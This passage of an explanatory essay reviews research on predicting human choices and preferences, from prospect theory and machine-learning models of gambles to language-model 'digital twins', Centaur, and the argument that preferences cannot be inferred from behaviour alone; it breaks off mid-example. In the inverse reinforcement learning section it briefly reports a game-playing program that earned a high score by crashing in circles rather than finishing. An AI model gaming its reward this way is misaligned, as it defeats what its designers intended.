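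In another task, people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The best model was only 24% complete. Its formula missed regularities in people's sequences that the lookup table could capture from the same data.

A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg and colleagues say they can't tell how far this explains prospect theory's 95% score. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends also reporting a model's restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that this measure tests how closely a model can fit artificial data. A good model should fit real behaviour closely and most artificial data badly.

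### What machine learning added

The older datasets were too small to show whether a more complicated theory would do better. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They then trained neural networks under different restrictions. One had to follow expected utility but could learn any utility function, another could also learn any way of distorting probabilities, and a third could use all the information about both gambles however it liked. They scored each network by how often it favoured the gamble that most people chose:

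| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned functions | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network gained 2.5 points over prospect theory, mainly because the value people put on a gamble depended on what the other gamble offered. Peterson and colleagues then built the mixture in the last row, which has two utility functions, only one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities. The mixture learns which to use for each problem. It recovered about three quarters of the gain, so a fairly simple description was almost as accurate as the network, though finding it required the large dataset and the network.

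Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, gave a machine learning system the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST, along with the ideas behind it. BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's expected value with a few outcomes they imagine, some of them in a biased way. The combined system, BEAST-GB, won a competition to predict choices in 60 new problems. According to the 2019 version of the paper, the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, and the runner-up, which used no machine learning, was not significantly worse than the winner.

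The 2019 version also expresses accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, the number of people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored about 24, the runner-up 23 and the entry without theory 15.

On three large datasets, BEAST-GB was more than 92% complete. On one of them, which combined 15 earlier experiments on simple gambles, BEAST alone was only 36% complete because it overestimated how sensitive participants were to expected values. With machine learning added, BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, but a version of the decades-old prospect theory reached 93.8% without it. These percentages use random guessing as the baseline, so they aren't directly comparable with Fudenberg and colleagues' figures.

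BEAST-GB also worked on experiments it had not seen. When Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the remaining one, it was 85% complete on average. For problems that appeared in several experiments, its error was 10% lower than that from assuming people would choose as they had in the other experiments. This is encouraging for extrapolation, since the model had learned something general about how people choose. But the new experiments still involved gambles, and the model predicted only what share of people would choose each one. Researchers have since trained language models such as Centaur on choices from many kinds of experiment at once.

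### When detail makes predictions worse

A more detailed model has more parameters to estimate from the same data. If there isn't enough data, the model fits random variation as well as real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting.

The lookup table shows how quickly this can happen. It has to learn 50 separate predictions, one for each gamble, while prospect theory has four parameters. The table worked well because about 178 students had priced each gamble. If it had only one student's price for each, its predictions for other students would include that student's quirks and miss their own, and its expected squared error would be about 130, roughly twice the lowest possible error. That is worse than the naive rule's 103.81, so a model detailed enough to be the best available can be the worst when data is scarce. With two prices per gamble, the table's error would be about 98, and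 it would need around 30 prices per gamble to match prospect theory.

Peterson and colleagues saw the same thing with real models. When the amount of data was typical of earlier experiments, researchers' hand-written theories usually beat the neural networks, but the networks did better as the data grew. They suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple partly because small datasets could not support complicated ones.

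One person rarely supplies enough data to fit even a simple theory. Suppose Ann says she would pay $15.22 for the 10% ticket. Prospect theory with the students' parameters predicts that price, but so does a version in which she values money in proportion to its amount and treats the 10% chance as 15.2%. If the prize were $10,000, the first would predict about $1,700 and the second about $1,520. More answers about $100 tickets with a 10% chance could not distinguish the two versions, so someone would have to ask her about different prizes or probabilities.

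*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) criticises the usual completeness score for using only a theory's best-fitting parameter values and ignoring how many other values would fit badly. The paper proposes a version that lowers a theory's score for allowing values that fit badly. This seems a fairer test when the aim is to predict someone whose parameters are still uncertain.

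Data from other people can fill some of the gap. Suppose people's true prices for the ticket differ from the group average with a variance of 4, and any single answer differs from that person's true price with a variance of 36. We could estimate Ann's true price from her own answers, from the group average, or from a weighted combination of the two. The expected squared errors would be:

| Number of answers from Ann | Her answers only | Group average only | Best combination |
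|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

With only three answers from Ann, we would do better to ignore them than to rely on them alone. The best combination gives her answers a weight of 25%, rising to 80% when she has given 36. This is called pooling, and it follows the same logic as a wife's well-judged projection of her own tastes onto her husband.

Peterson and colleagues pooled data in a similar way by training their mixture model on everyone and then adjusting it to each participant. Its average squared error on a participant's other choices was 0.058, about 8% lower than the 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way. The more detailed model therefore predicted even individuals' choices better, once it had been fitted mostly on other people's data. Pooling is less accurate for unusual people, however. If Ann differs greatly from everyone else, a few answers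 from her won't move the estimate far enough from the average.

### Predicting whole lives

Gambles are close to the most favourable case for prediction, because the question itself contains nearly everything that matters. The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction in much harder conditions, using an American study that had followed thousands of families with children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams information from the children's first nine years and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The teams' errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used.

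To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and 2,121 children to learn from. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average grade for every child and 1 is perfect prediction. The model therefore cut squared error by 19%, which reduces the typical error by only about 10%.

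Some of the other outcomes are hard to score because they are rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for every family would have been right 94% of the time without identifying any family at risk.

Lundberg and colleagues split the error of any such prediction into two parts:

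expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between children who look identical in the data, while learning error comes from misestimating the average outcome for such children. To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because their children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

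Some of the causes came after the data ended. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella dropped out of school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and did well while he worked in the dining room. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement and played video games, and his average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working in the basement.

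Other causes were already present but missing from the data, or recorded too crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. Hennessey answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her grades averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them after they knew the outcomes, and other children may have had similar experiences with no effect on their grades.

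More questions would have captured some of this, but they would also have increased the learning error. Even if every piece of information had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Nobody can build a table of outcomes for every combination, so nobody knows the lowest possible error. An R² of 0.19 could mean that the models were poor or that they were close to the best possible with this data.

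Different data may help more than better algorithms. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive and educational outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The paper warns that the results may not apply to today's pupils. But an essay may record things about a child that no one thought to put in a questionnaire.

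These results suggest that it will be hard to forecast where Fred will be living in ten years, or what he will have come to like by then. They matter less for extrapolating his preferences, because an extrapolation can specify some of the events that a forecaster would have to guess. We don't need to predict whether Bella's father will die to work out what she would have wanted at 15 if he had lived. But a model still has to predict her response correctly, and that depends on details like the neighbour and the basement.

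Learning error is a bigger obstacle for extrapolation than it was for the Challenge. The teams could learn from the grades of 2,121 children, but nobody has an example of a person's wishes after fifty years of ideal reflection. A model therefore can't learn those wishes from past cases and has to derive them from an understanding of how people change their minds.

### Copying the decision process

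This is the best reason to want a model that reaches its answers the way the person does. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds such models for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models assume that a person first simplifies each fact about a patient, for instance by noting only whether the patient has dependents, not how many, and then adds up the simplified facts and compares the totals. The software learns the simplifications and how much each one counts from one person's choices, and it allows one fact to change how the person treats another.

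In the model of one participant's preferences, having any dependents mattered a great deal, while having two instead of one mattered much less. Extra years of life from the transplant counted only if the patient had no dependents. A standard linear model, in which every additional dependent counts the same, could not represent either pattern.

The gain in accuracy was tiny. Across 15 participants in one study, the two-stage model and the linear one both averaged 90%. Across 40 in another, the best two-stage version scored 90% and the linear model 89%. For the participant just described, the scores were 78% and 76%, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. If we only wanted to predict similar choices, we would have little reason to prefer the more faithful model.

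A linear model can predict a person's choices well in familiar cases and still fail when the cases change. Suppose a woman cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, and nearly all the pairs she has judged compare a patient who has none with a patient who has one or two. A linear model will predict those choices well. But if two patients are otherwise alike and one has a single child while the other has six, the model will predict that she strongly prefers the parent of six, when she is indifferent. This error would be hard to detect from her earlier choices.

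Even the two-stage model describes only how she uses each fact, not why. It therefore can't show whether she would start taking children into account if she learned that the state doesn't look after large families.

It is also hard to confirm that a model has found the real process. Cousins and colleagues tested theirs on simulated people whose rules they had written. One rule gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The model recovered both thresholds, but the simulated people followed the kind of rule it was designed to find. With real participants, there is no written rule to check against, and several processes could produce the same choices.

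Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as recommending films. They think faithful models matter more in medicine and other moral decisions, where people expect reasons and nobody can look up the right answer. One participant in an earlier study worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. With a readable model, someone with that worry can at least inspect the rule and reject it if it differs from their own.

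## Language models built to answer as a particular person

Each model in the previous section handles one kind of question. A model fitted to Ann's choices between gambles can't predict whether she trusts the courts. Digital twins are more general because they are built from language models, which can respond to any question put into words.

### How researchers build a twin

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every twin loses information, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. A twin is therefore a coarse model of the person, although its underlying language model contains a lot of general knowledge about people.

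Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for *Twin-2K-500*, in four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. The first three sessions contained 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to risk. They set aside 88 of these questions as a test. Some came from well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and the others asked whether people would buy various products at given prices.

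For each participant, the researchers put all the questions and answers except the 88 test questions into one long text. They gave this text to a language model, told it to answer as that person, and asked it the test questions. In the fourth session, the participants answered the test questions again. The researchers could then compare the model's answers with the person's original answers, and use the person's second set to estimate the noise ceiling.

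The twins scored 71.7%, with partial credit for close answers on numerical scales. People scored 81.7% when predicting themselves in this way, so the twins reached 88% of that score. But random answers scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random answers and people's own consistency.

Researchers can also train the language model on people's answers (fine-tuning) instead of putting them in the prompt. Toubia and colleagues tried this on a small scale, along with about a dozen other variations, and none scored above 71.9%.

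### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues used interviews instead of questionnaires. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer asked people to tell their life stories and give their views on current issues, and it improvised follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

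The researchers gave the language model, GPT-4o, the whole transcript and notes on the participant that it had generated earlier, when told to act as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist or a demographer. They instructed it to describe the kind of person who would pick each option and consider which option fitted the participant best before choosing an answer.

The study became known for its 85% figure, which is easy to misread. The Decoder's *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy* treats it as plain accuracy. The twins' accuracy on the survey was about 69%, and, as explained earlier, the 85% comes from dividing that by people's own consistency.

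Twins built only from a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71 on the same questions, and twins built from a paragraph the person had written about themselves had a ratio of 0.70. The interview twins did better than both. They also better predicted people's scores on the Big Five personality traits, with a correlation equal to 0.80 of the ceiling, compared with 0.75 for the written paragraph and 0.55 for demographics.

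The interviews made no significant difference to the average error in five economic games played for real money. One of these was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else.

The survey average also mixes very different kinds of question. The interview twins were right 97% of the time about people's marital status, but only 47% of the time about whether people thought others could be trusted. An interview about someone's life will usually reveal whether they are married. Questions about attitudes matter much more for extrapolating preferences, and the twins were generally less accurate on those.

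### Asking the same people about something new

Peng and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, later ran 19 new studies with its participants, asking questions unrelated to the original survey. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a particular job.

Peng and colleagues also tested twins given only 14 demographic facts about each person, to see what the long survey records contributed. These twins scored 0.746 for closeness to people's answers. The hundreds of further answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences given to the full twins raised this score only to 0.748, which was not a significant difference.

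Correlations across people showed more of a benefit. The full twins' average of 0.20 compares with 0.15 for demographics alone and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. (The last figure is above zero partly because some studies showed different people different versions of a question.)

Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. The full twins predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly rank the second person as feeling less in control.

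A correlation of 0.20 is also too low to improve accuracy much. Even after the best possible rescaling, predictions this weakly correlated with the truth have only 4% less squared error than guessing the average for everyone (0.20² = 0.04), which makes the typical error about 2% smaller.

Either the language model was failing to use the information about each person, or the information was not very useful. To find out which, Peng and colleagues tried XGBoost, a conventional machine learning method. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' survey records and answers to the new question, then had it predict the other participants' answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the average correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29.

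This suggests that much of the problem is the limited information in the records. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet their correlation was as high as that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, though their accuracy only matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75. A better language model could probably predict somewhat better from the same records, but someone's scores on 19 personality tests apparently aren't much help in predicting how they will answer an unrelated question.

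### Recurrent faults

**Too little variation.** Twins' answers tend to vary less than people's. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation. Peng and colleagues also found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the language model's default answer but 0.252 away from the real person's.

Low variation can be right, though, because weak evidence calls for answers close to the average, as with guesses about a spouse's tastes. If the twins' answers correlate with people's at 0.20, the best guesses would vary only a fifth as much as people's real answers. If the twins' answers varied as much as people's do, with the same correlation, their squared error would be 60% higher than from always guessing the average.

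Peng and colleagues propose human-like variation as a benchmark for progress. This benchmark suits anyone who wants a realistic simulated population. But someone who wants to know what Ann prefers should care more about raising the correlation between predicted and actual answers, since adding variation without knowing more about her makes the predictions about her worse.

**Stereotyping.** A twin may also rely on what is typical of the person's demographic group. To measure this, Peng and colleagues compared each full twin with one given only the person's demographics. The two twins' answers differed by 0.132 on average, about half the difference between the full twin's answers and the real person's.

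**Unusual people.** The surrogates in the stroke study had high hit rates but rarely recognised a patient with an uncommon wish, and digital twins can have the same problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for it by scoring models separately on people who were low or high on personality traits. The models had been given text written by the person or the person's Big Five scores. Their answers often stayed close to the population norm or to the model's own defaults, even when their average error was low. The older GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

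Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

Twins are often more knowledgeable and rational than the people they model, so they do better on questions that have a correct answer. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after showing a number that normally pulls people's guesses towards it. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so the number had no effect on them. Another question was about a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the patient but protected against a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

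Extrapolating Fred's preferences means giving him more knowledge and time to reason, but a twin can differ from its person in other ways too. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", but add that some of the twins' values come from the language model. When Toubia and colleagues asked about increasing deportations, about 45% of people were in favour, while 74% of the twins were opposed. Some people might change their minds if they knew more, but a political leaning in the language model would produce the same gap. Similarly, a twin that accepts the vaccine might be giving the answer its person would reach after thinking about the odds, or the answer the language model would give for anybody.

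Part of the cause may be the way companies turn language models into assistants. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or reason correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments. The further training consistently made models worse at predicting what people did, whatever the model's size or developer.

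People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. Peng and colleagues found that twins did this strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that the researchers had designed. The twins had probably picked up the classic result from the language model's training data. Testing twins on well-known experiments can therefore make them look much better at extrapolation than they would be, because extrapolation usually involves new questions.

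**People's opinions are less consistent with one another than those of their language-model twins.** In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues found that the correlation between answers to pairs of survey questions averaged 0.12 for people and 0.36 for twins given only demographic information. Knowing that a twin was conservative therefore helped predict its other opinions more than it would for a real person. Women who oppose gun control and support a right to abortion are easy to find, but a model that overestimates how closely opinions are correlated will tend to get one of their two answers wrong.

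### What newer models have changed

For the same revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview, and they tested twins built from people's other survey answers as well as from interviews. On 132 of the questions, their results can be compared with always predicting the most common answer:

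| Prediction based on | Hit rate | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 57.2% | 0% |
| Demographics | 58.6% | 6% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 51% |
| Other survey answers | 68.0% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 68% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% |

The last column measures only the improvement over always giving the most common answer, with people's own consistency as the upper limit. The usual ratio makes twins that combined both sources look better, at 0.91, because always giving the most common answer would already score 0.73.

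The combined twins also avoided two of the faults that Peng and colleagues had found, at least on these kinds of questions. They matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, whereas twins given only demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75%. The combined twins also matched the person's answers slightly more often than they matched a prediction from the person's demographics.

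Whether the newer language model caused the improvement is less clear. It beat GPT-4o by about four percentage points on the survey, whatever information the twins were given. But GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs, and after a statistical correction for this, the two models performed about equally well. Peng and colleagues had also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was only 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1.

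The choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Park and colleagues often predicted a person's attitudes from their other attitudes, or from an interview about their life and opinions. They estimate that the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects on which the twins had less relevant information, so their studies are a better test of whether twins can answer unfamiliar questions.

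The models also did well with much less information about each person. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the hit rate on the full set of scored survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A short summary of the interview worked almost as well as the whole transcript, so the models were mostly using what people had said rather than how they had said it.

The new twins predicted personality better too. The predictions of twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's Big Five scores, but their average error on a scale from 1 to 5 was 0.65, the same as predicting the sample's average score on each trait for everyone. As with the islanders' ratings of bananas and snakebite, the correlation was high largely because most people score higher on the same traits. Twins given both interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.47, compared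 with 0.30 for people's own answers two weeks apart.

The twins made no similar progress on the economic games. With each game scored from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and every kind of twin had an error between 0.27 and 0.29. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions, so there was room for improvement. A smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the participants' data reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

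Two-hour interviews about people's lives therefore helped to predict their stated views, but not what they did with money. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* similarly found with Psych-201 that giving models information about a participant did not improve predictions of that person's behaviour. A twin may predict what Ann says about generosity without predicting how much she will give away.

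Some faults were worse with the newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, than with GPT-4o. Given only demographics, GPT-4o's answers had 94% of the spread of people's answers, while Opus 5.5's had 70%. Adding interviews and surveys raised Opus 5.5's figure to 87%. In five social science experiments, Opus 5.5's interview twins typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold, compared with about threefold for GPT-4o's.

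The original paper also reported a correlation of 0.98 between the experiments' effects in people and in their twins, one of its most striking claims. After the researchers corrected the effect sizes for one of the five experiments, the correlation for the original twins fell to 0.68. Neither figure is very informative, because each is based on only five experiments.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and another owns a share of it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and they describe the remaining faults in detail. But the interviews are not public, which makes it harder for other teams to build competing twins of the same people than with *Twin-2K-500*.

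A good score on held-out questions doesn't show whether a twin can stand in for a person in research. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that researchers also need to show how many human answers they could do without and still reach a reliable conclusion. Someone who wants a twin to speak for Fred has the same problem, because matching his known answers doesn't show which of the twin's other predictions to trust.

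### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning an existing language model on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out in words.

In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. Centaur predicts the next choice from what has happened so far. Its information about the participant therefore comes from their earlier choices in the same experiment, whereas a digital twin usually starts with a record of the person's answers to other questions.

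Centaur also predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, and it could handle some changes to the experiments. For example, Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur made humanlike choices in a version with three slot machines, which was not in the training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

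Centaur's wide range doesn't make it a good starting point for twins. When Peng and colleagues gave it the records of the people in *Twin-2K-500*, it did worse than an ordinary GPT model. They suggest that the cause may have been the older language model underneath Centaur or the way they presented the questions.

Most of the criticism concerns what Centaur's success shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that could produce the choices. The same training would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that reaches the same answers in another way. On this view, Binz and colleagues need to defend their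 assumption that matching behaviour is enough.

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person could produce. O'Grady (2025), in a *Science* news article, reports that Centaur could recall far more digits and react far faster than people can. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist who tested the model with his colleagues, called it "absurd". These failures are stronger evidence against Centaur than the lack of a stated mechanism, because they show that it can behave as no person could when the task changes.

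*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested whether Centaur could act like a participant on its own. Predicting someone's next choice is easier, because the model is given the person's actual choices at every earlier step. Suppose Ann is choosing between slot machines and repeats her previous choice 90% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, but if it has to make all the choices itself, it will pick the same machine every time. In three tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices accurately, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs.

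This is a serious problem for extrapolation over long periods. If a model were predicting what Fred would think after a year of reflection, no real Fred could supply the correct answer after each step, so the model would have to continue from its own predictions. Any systematic error could then affect everything that followed.

Binz says in the article on Kritik Bakis that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments on a computer before running them with people, or to develop new theories of behaviour. Neither use requires Centaur to think as people do, provided someone eventually checks the results against human data.

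*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used AI agents to develop theories of how people choose, based on experiments in which Centaur simulated 25 participants at a time. The researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. This supports Binz's claim that Centaur can help produce useful theories. But the theories predict how often people in general will choose each option, so the test doesn't show that Centaur can predict a particular person's choices.

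## Why predicting choices does not reveal preferences

Centaur and the digital twins make many mistakes, but extrapolating preferences would be hard even if they made none. Suppose a model could predict everything Ann would do in any situation. It still might not show what she wants, because people sometimes act against their own preferences, and correct predictions of their actions don't show when this happens.

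AI researchers meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Programmers can easily write the wrong function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a game in which a program never finished the course because crashing round in circles earned it a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Inverse planning, which we used to infer Ann's favourite café from her walk, is the same kind of calculation.

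Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give two reasons to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. One is to build a machine that imitates an expert, in which case the function doesn't have to match what the expert wants as long as the machine performs well. The other is to find out what the person wants. Accurate predictions of a person's choices show success at imitation, but they can't show that the inferred preferences are right.

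### Cake or salad

Suppose Ann's canteen offers cake and salad, and she takes the cake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann divide any explanation of such behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how they turn wants into actions. The planner includes all of Ann's reasoning and all of her biases. A planner-reward pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces exactly what she does. Three pairs that they use in their proof can be applied to the cake:

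| Explanation | Worth of cake | Worth of salad | How she chooses | What she would take without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most to her | Cake |
| Self-defeating salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least to her | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever it is worth | Either |

All three explanations predict that Ann will take the cake tomorrow. To correct her mistakes, we keep each explanation's reward and replace its planner with one that always gets her the best available option. The three explanations then lead to completely different conclusions about what to give her, as the last column shows.

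If two theories in physics always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either one to make them, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. But two explanations of Ann's lunches can predict the same choices and still imply different preferences, and a helper who relies on the wrong explanation will bring her the wrong lunch.

Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If we doubled the price of the cake and she switched to salad, each explanation could be extended to fit. Perhaps she loves cake but not at that price, perhaps she is self-defeating and now wants the expensive cake, or perhaps she habitually takes whatever is cheap. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour to explain. A thoroughly self-defeating salad-lover would say that she loves cake, because saying so makes her less likely to be given salad.

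Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that behaviour can't reveal the scale of someone's rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action is best. The second is that two possible wants may lead to the same choice in someone's current surroundings. If the cake is always nearest the till, Ann may choose it because she is in a hurry, and moving the cake would help to show whether she is. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because it remains even when the observer knows what Ann would do in every possible environment.

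### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any set of preferences. Any reward function fits Ann's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly what she does. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without some further assumption.

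This also limits how safely a machine could act for her. Suppose cake and salad could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ann. A machine that always serves cake might be giving her −1 when salad would have given her 1, a loss of 2, and always serving salad carries the same risk. Choosing by coin flip cuts the worst average loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, it loses at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function.

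Scientists can usually ignore results like this, because absurd hypotheses tend to be complicated. A theory in which gravity reverses next Tuesday fits all the data so far, but it needs an extra clause to specify the reversal. Scientists can therefore reject it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the simplest planner-reward pair would likewise be the right one, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

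The proof starts with the shortest program that describes Ann's behaviour in every situation. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any pair that fits her into a program that also describes her behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program.

All three explanations of the cake come close to this minimum. For the creature of habit, the planner is the behaviour program with an instruction to ignore the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. For the cake-lover, the reward function runs the behaviour program and gives 1 to whatever Ann would do and 0 to everything else, while the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The self-defeating version uses the cake-lover's planner and reward function with a minus sign added to each.

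Minus signs can also turn the true explanation into a false one that fits equally well. The pair of planner and rewards that describes Ann best includes all her real tastes and biases. We can make a second pair by reversing every reward and adding a step to the planner that reverses them back before using them. This new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer, but it implies that Ann wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

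We could have run into this problem with the cafés. The noisy-rational formula depends only on β times each option's value, so changing β from 1 to −1 and reversing the sign of every value leaves all the probabilities the same. Ann would then have walked to the far café because she liked it less. We ruled that out only by assuming that β was positive.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one that can express steps such as "pick the highest number" briefly. Someone could invent a language that writes the true explanation of Ann as a single 0 and takes pages for everything else, but they would need to know that explanation first. The proof also assumes the observer knows Ann's behaviour perfectly, which makes the result stronger, since a real observer would know less.

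Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is *more* complicated than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a realistic planner would have to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of Ann would have to include how strongly this affects her, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

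It would also involve many judgements about what counts as a mistake, and people judge this differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If these judgements add information that isn't in Ann's behaviour, the true pair needs a longer program. The usual way of favouring simple hypotheses halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so if the true pair needs 100 more bits than the creature-of-habit explanation, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

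The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were the simplest, its exact reverse would be almost as simple.

Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help much. Penalising slow programs doesn't count against the creature-of-habit explanation, because it takes no longer to run than the behaviour program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three explanations in the table. But one could then treat Ann as a creature of habit in some situations and a rational cake-lover in the rest, and so divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

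### Looking inside the head

The theorem is about behaviour, so evidence about how Ann reaches her decisions might still help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards would give him a better hand than hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She could fold, which would give him the money, but she calls, so the better hand will win it.

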